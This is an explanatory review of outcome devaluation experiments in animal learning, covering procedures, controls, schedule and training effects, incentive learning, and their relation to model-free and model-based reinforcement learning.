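# Outcome devaluation experiments and how reward changes reach behavior

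## What does an outcome devaluation experiment test, and how is it run?

Psychologists and neuroscientists use outcome devaluation to find out what an animal has learned when it learns to work for a reward. In the standard version, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive while the lever is out of reach. Afterwards, they return the lever with the pellet dispenser disconnected and count the presses. This procedure separates what the reward is worth now from what the animal learned while the reward was still good. The same separation matters when programmers change an artificial agent's reward rule after the agent has finished training.

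A trained rat may press a lever because it wants a pellet and has learned that pressing produces one, or because pressing was rewarded in that box before and the box itself now triggers the movement. Watching the rat doesn't show which explanation is right, since it presses either way.

Psychologists describe the two explanations as associations. On the stimulus-response (S-R) account, which goes back to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, a reward strengthens a link between the situation and the response that preceded the reward. The link contains no information about the pellet. On the response-outcome (R-O) account, the rat associates pressing with the specific outcome it earns, and presses when it wants that outcome. A rat can in principle learn both. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, uses the two associations to define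 two kinds of behavior. A goal-directed action depends on knowledge of the outcome and on the outcome's current value. A habit is a response that the situation triggers and that continues unchanged when its outcome loses value. The accounts make different predictions only if the pellet loses value after training, so the experiment devalues it then.

### Train, devalue, test

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran an early and influential version of the experiment. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one food and received a second food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then used illness to make some rats dislike the earned food and the others dislike the second food. In a later test without food, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others. This held whether the two foods had come on separate days or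 in strict alternation within each session.

Training, the first of the three stages, establishes the response. Experimenters usually reward only some presses, because an animal rewarded with a pellet for every press soon stops pressing when the pellets stop, leaving too few presses to measure.

Experimenters have to devalue the pellets while the rat can't press the lever. If the rat fell ill straight after pressing, the illness would act as a punishment, which can weaken an S-R link directly, whatever the rat knows about pellets. So the experimenters retract the lever and give the rat free pellets, or feed it in a different cage, and it never experiences a press followed by nausea. If it later presses less, it must have combined the knowledge that pressing gives pellets with the separate knowledge that pellets are now bad.

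The test withholds rewards for a similar reason. If presses still produced pellets, the rat could learn during the test to stop pressing, because each press would bring a pellet it now finds disgusting. Without pellets, the rat can rely only on what it learned before the test. Psychologists call this an extinction test because a response that earns nothing gradually dies out, or extinguishes.

Testing without the reward can change the conclusion. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to earn sucrose solution by pulling a chain and pressing a lever in sequence, in an order that differed between rats. Half the rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, immediately after drinking the sucrose. The other half received it six hours later, a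 delay that had not devalued sucrose in earlier experiments. In the extinction test the next day, the immediately injected rats made fewer of the second response than the late-injected rats did, but just as many of the first. When the sequence earned sucrose again two days later, the immediately injected rats quickly reduced both responses. From the rewarded session alone, a researcher would have concluded that both responses depended on knowledge of the sucrose's value.

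Brain damage can also affect the two kinds of test differently. In *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000), damage to a taste region of the cortex weakened the effect of devaluation in rats, but only in extinction. A plausible explanation is that rats given food during the test could taste that it had lost its appeal, while rats tested without it had to remember.

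Extinction tests tend to be brief, often five or ten minutes. All the rats press less as the test goes on, so a clear difference between groups at the start may disappear by the end. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the length of the period analyzed can therefore bias the conclusion, toward goal-directed control if the period is short and toward habit if it is long. They recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of pressing over time for both conditions.

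### Illness or a full stomach

Most laboratories lower the worth of a food in one of two ways. (The wider term revaluation covers any change after training in what an outcome is worth, up or down.)

One way to devalue the food is to pair it with illness. *Stimulus control of habits* used a typical procedure in which rats had 15 grams of sucrose pellets for half an hour in a separate cage, then an injection of lithium chloride, on each of three days. Animals readily connect a taste with later nausea, and the resulting aversion can be nearly total. This method also leaves the rat hungry, so a drop in pressing is hard to attribute to a full stomach. Its main drawback is that the aversion lasts. Researchers cannot easily reverse it to test the same animal when it values the food again, so they usually compare separate groups. They must also make sure that the illness has not put the rat off the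 chamber or food in general.

The other way is specific satiety: letting the animal eat its fill of one food just before the test, commonly during an hour of free access. The effect wears off, so each animal can serve as its own comparison. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, mice ate either the pellets they had worked for or their ordinary grain for an hour, took a five-minute extinction test, and repeated the procedure with the other food the next day.

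However, eating one food can also reduce responding for another. The rats in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* pressed less for pellets after a meal of pellets, and also after a meal of plain chow. A drop after a meal of pellets therefore means little unless it is larger than the drop after a comparable meal of another food. *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* acknowledges this limitation in its own experiment, in which mice drank their fill of sucrose before the test, with no alternative food as a comparison.

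Satiety may also make it harder for an animal to recall the food, in addition to making the food less appealing. Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, studied a known effect in which a sound that predicts a certain food makes a rat press more on a lever that earned the same food. Earlier studies had found that this effect survives a taste aversion to the food, so it seems to depend on the food's identity and hardly at all on its value. An hour of free drinking abolished the effect. Panayi and Killcross suggest that long exposure reduces the rat's ability to recall the food's sensory qualities. If so, a sated rat may press less partly because it recalls the food less easily.

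Satiety and taste aversion can give different results in the same animals. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that had learned to press a lever for grain pellets pressed less when full of pellets than when full of sucrose, which indicates goal-directed action. After a taste aversion, responding in the same experiment looked habitual. Watson and colleagues suggest this may be because feeding an animal before a test changes its situation enough to restore goal-directed control. Researchers looking for habits generally use taste aversion, and a claim that a response is or is not a habit should include the method used.

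### What the controls are for

A rat that has been ill may press less for reasons unrelated to the pellets. The usual control is an unpaired group, which eats the same pellets and receives the same injections as the paired group, but on separate days, so the groups differ only in whether illness follows the food. The six-hour delay in the sucrose experiment served the same purpose. Some laboratories inject the control animals with salt water instead. This comparison is weaker because those animals never fall ill, so it can't separate the effect of the aversion from any general effect of illness.

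A second outcome that keeps its value is a stricter control. Adams and Dickinson used free food for this purpose, so both groups became ill and developed an aversion, but to different foods. Many later experiments train two responses, each with its own outcome, and devalue one outcome. If the rat drops only the response that earned the devalued food, then sickness, fullness or sluggishness can't explain the change. However, Watson and colleagues note that rats trained with two responses and two outcomes tend to stay goal-directed regardless of the training method, so this control can prevent the habit a researcher hoped to study.

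Two further tests check whether the devaluation worked. In a consumption test, the experimenters offer the food and measure how much the animal eats. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, researchers fed some rats pellets and others sucrose for twenty minutes, then offered pellets to all of them. The pellet-fed rats ate far less. In a reacquisition test, usually run after the extinction test, pressing the lever delivers food again. Rats that dislike the pellets will not keep working for them. Adams and Dickinson used this test to confirm that the aversions to the free and earned foods were about equally strong. Without that result, a critic could have argued that one group had learned its aversion better.

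These checks matter most when pressing does not change. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats chose between a lever for saccharin, a sweetener, and a lever for cocaine. Pairing saccharin with illness cut their saccharin intake from 26.9 to 4.3 milliliters, but in the extinction test they still favored the saccharin lever, just as untreated rats did. Without the intake figures, a reader would suspect that the pairing had failed to devalue the saccharin.

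### Reading the result

| Extinction test | Consumption and reacquisition tests | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Devalued animals press less than controls | The animals reject the food | The response depended, at least in part, on the outcome's current worth |
| Devalued animals and controls press alike | The animals reject the food | The result fits a habit, and also several other explanations |
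| Devalued animals and controls press alike | The animals still want the food | The devaluation failed, and the extinction test is uninformative |

On a pure S-R account, nothing that happens to the pellet away from the lever should affect pressing, so if devalued rats press less than a good control group, information about the outcome has reached the response. Rats with a strong aversion to the pellet usually still press a little, and some researchers take this remaining pressing as a sign that S-R links operate alongside goal-directed control. A partial drop in the group average can also come from a mix of rats that adjusted fully and rats that did not adjust at all.

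Unchanged pressing is harder to interpret. Rats can show it after overtraining, which is training continued long after they have learned the response well, and researchers commonly read it as habit. But Watson and colleagues list other possible reasons for finding no difference. The experiment may have too few animals to detect a real effect. The animals may be confused, or may never have learned which response produces which reward. They may also have noticed that the lever no longer produces the reward and be trying things out. A low score for goal-directed control is therefore only indirect evidence for a stimulus-response (S-R) link, and direct evidence for such links is scarce.

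### Reward, learned value and planning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how animals and computer programs learn from reward and penalty. In this field, the reward function is the rule, innate or programmed, that sets how much reward each situation yields. In a program, the designer writes this rule as code. For animals, Collins (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often take the reward function for granted, though it is far from obvious what it is. A learned value is a stored estimate, learned from past rewards, of the reward that will follow from a situation or an action. A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, such as "when in this box, press."

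Outcome devaluation separates reward from learned value. Pressing a lever does not itself feed a rat, but it has a high learned value after training because pellets used to follow it. Illness makes the pellets less rewarding, but does not by itself lower the value the rat has stored for pressing.

Whether behavior then changes depends on how the animal chooses. In model-free learning, an agent learns values or a policy from the rewards it experiences, without predicting which outcomes will follow. In model-based planning, the agent predicts the outcome of each action and evaluates that outcome when choosing. For example, suppose a rat has learned a maze with two successive turns and four boxes of food at the end. Left and then right leads to the best box, worth 4, and right and then right leads to a box worth 3. An experimenter then places the rat directly in the best box, where it finds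 that the food is now worth only 1. A planning rat will turn right at the start of its next run, because it recalculates where each path leads and what the food there is worth. A model-free rat still has a high stored value for turning left, and it will keep turning left until running the old route, perhaps many times, has lowered that value.

Collins cautions that the common pairing of goal-directed action with model-based planning, and of habit with model-free learning, does not divide up the underlying processes well. One difficulty is that a model-free agent compares stored values and still prefers the action with the higher expected reward, even if that expectation is out of date, whereas an S-R link holds no expectation of reward. Both would leave a rat pressing for pellets it no longer wants, so the extinction test alone cannot tell them apart.

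## When do rats stop working for a devalued reward, and when do they carry on?

In the earliest devaluation experiments with lever pressing, the rats kept pressing. Adams (1980) trained rats to press for sucrose pellets and then paired the pellets with illness. In the extinction test, these rats pressed as much as rats that still liked the pellets. They did press less once the lever delivered pellets again, so they had learned the aversion. Two studies from the mid-1970s had also found no effect of devaluation. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson found the opposite in their experiment with earned and free food.

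The two experiments trained the rats differently. Nelson (2006) reviews both procedures in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. In 1980 the rats had one session in which every press earned a pellet, then four half-hour sessions on an interval schedule, in which a pellet became available after 60 seconds on average and the next press collected it. Earlier presses earned nothing. In 1981 the rats earned 50 pellets at one per press and 50 more on a ratio schedule, which gave a pellet after nine presses on average.

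Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, point out that all of the early failures came from interval schedules. But the amount of training may also have differed. Four half-hour sessions at a pellet a minute could supply about 120 pellets, in addition to those from the first session, while the 1981 rats received 100 in total. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and the next experiments varied schedule and amount of training separately.

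### More practice or more pellets?

Adams (1982) varied the amount of training. Rats earned either 100 or 500 pellets, at one per press, and half of each group then acquired an aversion to the pellets. In the extinction test, the averse rats pressed less than their controls after 100 rewarded presses, but just as much after 500. All the averse rats pressed less once pellets returned, so a weak aversion can't explain why those with longer training had kept pressing. The controls received only salt water, so illness itself might have reduced pressing, but that effect would have had to leave the rats with longer training unaffected.

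The 500-press rats had both pressed more and eaten more pellets than the others. To separate the effects of pressing and eating, Adams had other rats make about 500 presses for only 100 pellets, with 50 delivered at one per press and 50 at one per nine presses. Some rats completed this training in two days and others in ten. The two-day rats still pressed less after devaluation, so 500 presses alone are not enough to make pressing insensitive to it. The ten-day rats did not adjust, although they had made as many presses and earned as many pellets. Spreading training over more days therefore seems to matter, but the experiment didn't show why.

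A further experiment tested exposure to the pellets directly. All the rats first earned 50 pellets at one per press, and three groups then went separate ways:

- The "low" group earned 50 more pellets at one per ten presses.
- The "high" group continued on the same ratio schedule for nine sessions, until it had earned 500 pellets in total.
- The "yoked" group received free pellets in the box, with the levers retracted, on the same pattern as the high group. Only then did it make 500 presses on the ratio schedule.

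By the end, the yoked rats had as much experience of pellets as the high group but had pressed only about 550 times, similar to the low group, compared with the high group's 4,550. Only the low group was sensitive to devaluation.

This is hard to explain if practice builds the habit, because a pellet that arrives while the lever is out of reach has no press to strengthen. The free pellets may have weakened the other kind of learning, because a rat that has eaten hundreds of pellets without pressing may be slower to learn, or quicker to forget, that pressing produces them. It would then keep pressing after devaluation because it knew too little about this link, even if its habit were no stronger than usual.

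Overtraining also makes rats less likely to hold back when pressing a lever delays a reward. Dickinson and colleagues (1998) let rats earn either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers, then added free sucrose every 30 seconds on average. Pressing one of the levers now delayed the sucrose. The rats with less training pressed that lever less than the other one, while the rats with more training pressed both equally. This procedure, called omission training, changes what a press does without changing the food's value. Because overtraining has similar effects in omission and devaluation experiments, those effects are less likely to be specific to taste aversions.

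### Ratio against interval schedules

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) tested whether the reward schedule affects sensitivity to devaluation. After initial training at one pellet per press, rats had two sessions on either a ratio or an interval schedule and earned 30 rewards in each. The experiment had to rule out two simple explanations for any difference between the groups, since the interval schedule might have rewarded a different share of presses or spaced the rewards differently in time.

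The experimenters controlled for reward probability by giving a third group a ratio schedule on which each press was as likely to be rewarded as it was for the interval rats. They controlled for reward timing by giving a fourth group an interval schedule with the same gaps between rewards as the ratio rats experienced. Both ratio groups still pressed less after devaluation, while both interval groups pressed as much as their controls.

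Sixty rewards is little training compared with the 500 that Adams had used, so interval schedules can have their effect quickly. Perez and Dickinson cite three later studies that repeated the difference between schedules. The matching also ruled out an obvious explanation from learning theory. Many theories hold that the strength of response-outcome knowledge depends on the probability that a response will be rewarded, but the effect of devaluation differed between the schedules even though that probability was the same.

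### Dickinson's rate-correlation account

Dickinson (1985) proposed that a rat learns that pressing produces pellets by noticing that it gets more of them when it presses more. On this account, when the rat no longer experiences a correlation between its rate of pressing and its rate of reward, that knowledge stops supporting the response and the rat presses out of habit.

The two kinds of schedule differ sharply in this respect. On a ratio schedule the reward rate *Y* is proportional to the response rate *B*:

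*Y* = *nB*

where *n* is the share of presses that pay. If one press in ten pays, a rat that goes from 10 to 20 presses a minute goes from one pellet a minute to two. For interval schedules a widely accepted formula is

*Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*)

where *t* is the average interval and *a* is a constant that depends on the experimental conditions. With an interval of one minute and *a* set at 1 for illustration, 10 presses a minute earn about 0.91 pellets a minute and 20 presses earn about 0.95. Twice the work brings in about 5% more food. The curve is steep only when the rat presses very slowly: going from one press every ten minutes to one every five raises its earnings by about 80%.

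Perez and Dickinson's model divides a session into short stretches of time and gives the rat a memory of how many presses and pellets occurred in each of the last few. The rat calculates the correlation between presses and pellets across those stretches, then drops the oldest stretch from memory and adds the newest. A separate habit system strengthens pressing whenever a reward follows closely, and the model adds the two systems' outputs to produce the response.

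The model explains the effect of overtraining without any further assumption, because a rat can experience a correlation between presses and pellets only if its rate of pressing varies. A new rat presses irregularly, so some stretches of time contain many presses and many pellets, and others contain few of either. An experienced rat presses steadily, and if every stretch contains about the same number of presses, it experiences no correlation, even on a ratio schedule.

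Nelson tested how steady responding affects sensitivity to devaluation. Rats became insensitive as their pressing settled to a stable rate. When a change in the schedule or the size of the reward disrupted well-established pressing, even overtrained rats responded to devaluation. Both results fit Dickinson's account. The account fits less well with a third result, that rats stayed sensitive despite long training when their behavior had no consistent relationship with reward, because it predicts that a weak relationship produces habits. Nelson concluded that habits develop when the relationship between behavior and reward becomes predictable, rather than when it is weak.

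People show some of the expected effects too. Perez and Dickinson cite an experiment in which participants judged a key press a more effective cause of payouts on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, even when the probability or rate of payouts was matched. Reed, in *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, found a devaluation effect in an investment game only when responding and reward were more strongly related and players varied their responding enough to experience that relation.

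### Two responses, two foods

Interval schedules also differ from ratio schedules in that they reward pausing, since the longer a rat waits, the more likely its next press is to be rewarded. A rival explanation is that learning to pause may make pressing insensitive to devaluation.

Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) found evidence against this. One group of rats could choose between two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. A second group had one lever, which earned one of the foods on the same kind of schedule, and received the other food free at the same rate. Both groups gained equally from pausing. After extensive training, the rats with a choice pressed less for a devalued food, even when only one lever was present in the test. The rats with a single lever pressed just as much whether the experimenters had devalued the food they earned or the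 free one.

Rate correlation accounts for this result well. While a rat works at the left lever, it isn't pressing the right one or earning the food that the right one delivers. Because the rat keeps switching, each lever continues to have periods with both presses and reward and periods with neither, so the correlation survives long training.

Choice may also explain why some laboratories never saw the overtraining effect. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats to nose poke for one food and to make two other responses for a second food. They trained one of those two responses moderately and the other extensively. Devaluing the second food reduced both responses equally. In a later experiment, they even found that overtraining made responses more sensitive to devaluation.

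However, some of these experiments trained the responses in separate sessions. A rat can't switch between levers when only one is available that day, and a memory of the last few stretches of time would hold nothing about the other lever. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, also citing their own results. They gave rats two alternating levers, each available for minutes at a time with a one-minute gap between them, and much of the responding stayed sensitive to devaluation. They argue that the account would work only if rats had a larger memory that could combine episodes well separated in time.

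### Delay and reward rate

A more direct challenge came from Garr, Bushra and colleagues' *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation* (2019). According to Hu and colleagues' summary of one of the experiments, rats with moderate training on a single lever were sensitive to devaluation if rewards became available every 15 seconds on average, but not if the average was 45 seconds. After prolonged training, even the rats on the 45-second schedule had become sensitive.

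More training can make rats on lean schedules more sensitive to devaluation, although overtraining is supposed to make rats less sensitive. Garr and colleagues proposed an explanation based on contiguity, meaning how closely the reward follows the response. The press that earns a pellet is rewarded at once on either schedule, but on a lean schedule the typical press comes long before the next pellet, which makes it harder to learn what pressing does. On this view, rats on lean schedules start out insensitive because they have not yet learned the connection, and more training lets them learn it.

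In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017), rats pressed a lever on a 60-second interval schedule for 2, 8 or 16 days, with 10 or 11 rats per group. They then ate their fill of either the food they had earned or ordinary chow before a three-minute extinction test. Rats trained for 8 days pressed less if the food they had earned was devalued, but rats trained for 2 or 16 days did not.

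Hu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of reward rate from that of total reward. Each of their three experiments used 24 male rats and 15 training sessions. In the first, one lever earned food pellets and the other vanilla-flavored sucrose, in alternating five-minute periods. A "rich" group worked on 15-second intervals, while a "lean" group moved up to 90-second intervals over the first few days. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with illness. In extinction, the lean rats pressed less on the lever for the devalued food, while the rich rats pressed both levers about equally.

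This looks like the opposite of what Garr and colleagues found, but the rich rats had also earned about 1,400 rewards over training, against 470 for the lean rats. The second experiment therefore swapped the totals by leaving each lever in the box for about one minute at a time in the rich group and 24 minutes in the lean group. This time, both groups responded to devaluation.

The statistical evidence that the rich group was insensitive to devaluation is weaker than this summary suggests. In the first experiment, the direct test of whether devaluation affected the two groups differently was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09). The conclusion rests on separate comparisons within each group and on the rich rats pressing the devalued lever more than the lean rats did.

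The result for the lean group in the second experiment is firmer, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice makes habits. Each session had six 24-minute periods, so these rats spent 144 minutes at the levers, nearly five times as long as any rats in the first experiment. They earned about 700 rewards on each lever but still pressed less for the food that had made them ill.

In the third experiment, both levers earned the same pellets, but the rich lever delivered them on 15-second intervals (235 pellets in total) and the lean lever on 90-second intervals (700 pellets). Half the rats acquired an aversion to the pellets. They pressed both levers less than the other rats, and the difference was larger on the rich lever. Yet they kept up more of their earlier pressing on the rich lever than on the lean one, even though they had stopped eating the pellets altogether. Pressing on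 the rich lever was thus both more sensitive to devaluation and harder to abolish. Hu and colleagues suggest that a high rate of reward speeds up the growth of both response-outcome knowledge and habit, but they call this speculative because no one has tested the mechanism.

The clearest recent demonstration of the overtraining effect comes from mice, in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to watch single neurons while a habit forms, which requires holding the animal's head still. Their mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Every press earned a drink until the mouse had made 50 presses on each of two consecutive days. The mice then spent one day on 15-second intervals, followed by either two or seven days on 30-second intervals, in hour-long sessions. Before each of two ten-minute extinction tests,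 a mouse drank one flavor freely for 45 minutes. This was the flavor it had worked for before one test and the other flavor before the other test.

Of the 27 mice, those with two days of 30-second training pressed much less after drinking the flavor they had earned (p < 0.0001), while the overtrained mice, which had seven days, showed no difference (p = 0.63). In an omission test that followed, the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, and each press restarted the clock. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so received fewer drinks, and they still pressed more in an extinction test the next day. A test with separate mice had confirmed that mice can tell the two flavors apart. When the experimenters temporarily silenced part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, overtrained mice did respond to devaluation, so the free drink must have been enough to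 devalue the flavor.

Two days on an interval schedule left these mice sensitive, whereas two sessions had left the 1983 rats insensitive. How fast the animals pressed may partly explain the difference. The rules for topping up the mice's water stopped at 100 presses per session, which suggests that they pressed less than twice a minute. At that pace, if the presses were fairly evenly spaced, most of them would earn a reward on a 30-second interval schedule, and pressing more would earn noticeably more, so the schedule would have resembled a ratio schedule. If so, researchers can learn little from a schedule's name until they know how fast the animal responds.

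| Experiment | Levers that paid | Average interval | Training, and whether devaluation reduced pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams (1980), rats | One | 60 s | 4 sessions: no |
| Iguchi, rats | One | 60 s | 2 days: no; 8 days: yes; 16 days: no |
| Garr and colleagues, rats | One | 45 s | Moderate: no; prolonged: yes |
| Garr and colleagues, rats | One | 15 s | Moderate: yes |
| Manusky and colleagues, mice | One | 30 s | 2 days: yes; 7 days: no |
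| Hu and colleagues, rats, first two experiments | Two, in turn | 15 s | 470 rewards: yes; 1,400 rewards: no |
| Hu and colleagues, rats, first two experiments | Two, in turn | 90 s | 470 rewards: yes; 1,400 rewards: yes |

One sequence would fit all of these results. Early on, the rat doesn't know well enough what pressing produces, so devaluation has no effect. Once it learns this, devaluation reduces pressing. Much later, habit takes over and devaluation again has no effect. Richer schedules would move rats through the sequence faster, so a single test could find rats on a rich schedule in the middle phase and rats on a lean schedule in the first, or both groups in the middle. Hu and colleagues propose something close to this.

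The sequence is still a conjecture, because it combines experiments that used different species, foods and devaluation methods, and only Iguchi saw all three phases on one schedule. But it casts doubt on the usual interpretation of the classic interval experiments. The rats in the 1980 and 1983 experiments had little interval training, and they may have ignored devaluation because they had learned too little about the pellets, well before any habit had formed.

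### How dependable each condition is

After a short period of ratio training with a single lever and a single food, rats reliably press less once the food is devalued. Results after long ratio training are less consistent. Adams found insensitivity to devaluation after 500 rewards, both at one per press and at one per ten presses. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) tested whether goal-directed control grows stronger with time and found that it held up through overtraining. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, ten rats earned sucrose on a ratio of five presses and remained sensitive when tested after 5, 22 and 43 sessions. Those rats ate their fill before each test and were tested repeatedly, while Adams devalued the food with illness and compared separate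 groups, so differences in method may partly explain the disagreement.

The same paper shows that a signal can make rats insensitive to devaluation. In the five-press experiment, the lever was in front of the rats throughout. Other rats worked for the same sucrose in separate trials, each signalled by the arrival of the lever, and quickly became insensitive. A choice of levers helps keep rats sensitive, but signals can cancel that effect. In *Stimulus control of habits*, cues indicated which of two levers would be rewarded, and rats' responding became insensitive even with both levers available. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reliable signal lets the animal stop attending to its own response, and they note that making such signals less reliable has restored sensitivity. In their own experiments the levers were the only signals, which they think made the links between the situation and the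 response weak.

Animals are most likely to become insensitive to devaluation when they make one response for one food on an interval schedule, over many rewards and many days, with a clear signal that the response is about to be rewarded. None of these conditions guarantees insensitivity. Interval training alone left mice sensitive after two days, and long training on a 45-second schedule made rats more sensitive. The number of presses is an especially poor guide, since Adams's rats were still sensitive after 500 presses in two days. Animals most reliably stay sensitive when they can choose freely between two responses that earn different foods and no cue signals which response will be rewarded.

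Devaluing a food may change other behavior in a test even when it doesn't change lever pressing. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), extensively trained mice kept pressing a lever at a high rate after the food it used to deliver was devalued, but they checked the food tray less often for each press.

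## Must an animal experience the changed reward before it acts on the change?

A rat that ignores devaluation may have formed a habit, or may know too little about what the lever produces. But even a rat that knows exactly what the lever produces may not have found out that the food has lost its appeal. Bernard Balleine showed this in 1992 by changing rats' level of hunger between training and test.

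Edward Tolman argued in 1949 that an animal must learn what a food is worth in each bodily state by eating the food in that state. Dickinson and Dawson later named this process incentive learning. Clark Hull's 1943 theory instead predicted that a well-fed rat would press less for food than a hungry one even without this experience, because deprivation energizes behavior directly. A rat that planned with full knowledge of its own needs would also press less, because pellets are worth little on a full stomach.

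### Tasting the reward in the new state

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Before this training, half of the rats had eaten the pellets on a full stomach. After the last training session, Balleine gave half the rats in each group unlimited food, kept the others hungry, and ran an extinction test. The sated rats that had eaten pellets while full before training pressed less than the hungry rats, but the other sated rats pressed as much as the hungry ones.

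The rats ate pellets on a full stomach before they had learned to press the lever, so the experience can't have punished pressing. They could only have learned from it that pellets are unappealing when they are full, which they later combined with the knowledge that the lever produces pellets.

Balleine found that this experience also mattered when hunger increased rather than decreased. Rats that had pressed a lever for a new food while full did not press faster when they became hungry, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

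In earlier experiments, published in 1988 and 1989, Dickinson and Dawson switched rats from hunger to thirst. While hungry, the rats could press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for dry pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty. Sugar water relieves thirst and pellets don't, so rats whose lever had earned sugar water should have pressed more than rats whose lever had earned pellets. They did so only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty.

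Lopez and colleagues tested the shift from thirst to free access to water. For six days, 32 rats alternated between days of thirst and days with free water. Half drank the solution that would later be their reward on the thirsty days, and half drank it on the days with free water. The solution was either sucrose with a little bitter quinine, or maltodextrin, a starch product, with lemon juice. All the rats then learned to press for it while thirsty. Before the extinction test, half the rats in each group again had free access to water.

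| State when first drinking the solution | State at test | Presses without rewards, as % of last training session | Presses once rewards returned, as % of last training session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 | 85 |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66 | 96 |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107 | 77 |
| Sated | Sated | 40 | 71 |

The last group differed significantly from the other three combined in the main statistical test (p < 0.05). It differed only modestly from the rats tested thirsty, so the strongest evidence is the contrast between the two sated groups, at 107% and 40%. Once pressing delivered the solution again, both sated groups pressed less than the thirsty rats, relative to their training levels. The drink had therefore lost appeal for both sated groups, but only one had acted on this before tasting it again.

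Lopez and colleagues tested whether the rats had instead learned something about the box, such as that a now unattractive drink appeared there. They trained another 36 thirsty rats to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. Each rat had earlier drunk one solution while thirsty and the other while sated. When tested without thirst, the rats cut back on the response that had earned the solution they had drunk while sated. Both drinks had come in the same box, so the difference must have depended on knowing which response earned which drink.

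Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found the matching result that rats trained when not thirsty and tested when thirsty pressed more only if they had drunk the solution while thirsty. But the difference was small in the version with two responses, and only ten of the sixteen rats completed the experiment.

### An old estimate inside a working plan

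These experiments suggest that a planning rat uses memory to evaluate an outcome. Suppose that eating a pellet gives a reward of 5 to a hungry rat and 1 to a full one. A rat trained while hungry stores an estimate of 5 for pellets. When it is full, it correctly predicts that pressing will bring pellets, retrieves the 5, and presses. If it eats pellets while full, it can store a second estimate of 1 for pellets when full, and use it the next time it is full.

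A reward function can thus change while the planner keeps its old estimate of the outcome. (If hunger is instead described as an input to a fixed reward function, the reward for eating still changes and the estimate still does not.) Model-free learning fails differently, because it attaches an old value to the response itself. The planning rat knows what the response leads to and needs to correct only its estimate of the outcome. It can then change every response that it knows will produce the outcome, without further practice.

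Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a similar division in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. In his view, a thirsty rat's innate circuits already favor sugar water, and the learning part of its brain already predicts that sugar water is coming, but nothing connects the two. Some behavior can change without experience of the changed reward. Rats in the Dead Sea salt experiment approached a cue for salt the first time they lacked salt. Byrnes attributes this contrast partly to how soon the reward was due.

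### Does a taste aversion need a second taste?

Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that even when a food has been paired with illness, rats may have to taste it again before they act on the change. This is more surprising than it would be for hunger or thirst. Those states come and go, so it might seem reasonable for an animal to learn separately what food is worth in each, whereas after illness the food itself has turned bad.

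*Pleasures of the brain* recounts the holiday of Dickinson's that inspired the idea. Thirsty on a hot afternoon in Palermo, Dickinson found a market with watermelon stalls, tried the fruit for the first time and found it delicious. That evening he was violently sick from drinking too much red wine. A couple of days later, thirsty again, he still wanted watermelon when he set out for the market, but once there he found that it disgusted him. He went off the melon and not the wine because nausea attaches more readily to new flavors than to familiar ones.

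In the rat version, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session. Some were injected with lithium chloride immediately afterwards, which made them ill, and others after a delay too long to produce an aversion. Half of each group then drank sugar water again in a separate cage, while the other half drank plain water. The lecture *Two Kinds of Motivational State* describes these four groups. In the extinction test, only the rats that had been injected immediately and had then tasted sugar water again pressed less. Those injected immediately but given only plain water pressed as much as the rats injected after the delay, and stopped as soon as they later earned and tasted sugar water.

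Balleine and Dickinson proposed two steps. First, illness leaves a hidden aversion to the sugar water. The rat discovers this aversion when it next tastes the sugar water and feels sick, and only then lowers the estimate of the sugar water's value that guides its pressing. If sugar water had simply become a signal that illness would follow, one pairing should have been enough to reduce pressing.

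Dickinson and Balleine also argue that conscious feeling links bodily reactions to the value an animal assigns to a goal. They acknowledge that an unconscious mechanism could in principle do this too. The data on pressing don't settle the question, because they show that the rat needs contact with the sugar water but not what that contact feels like.

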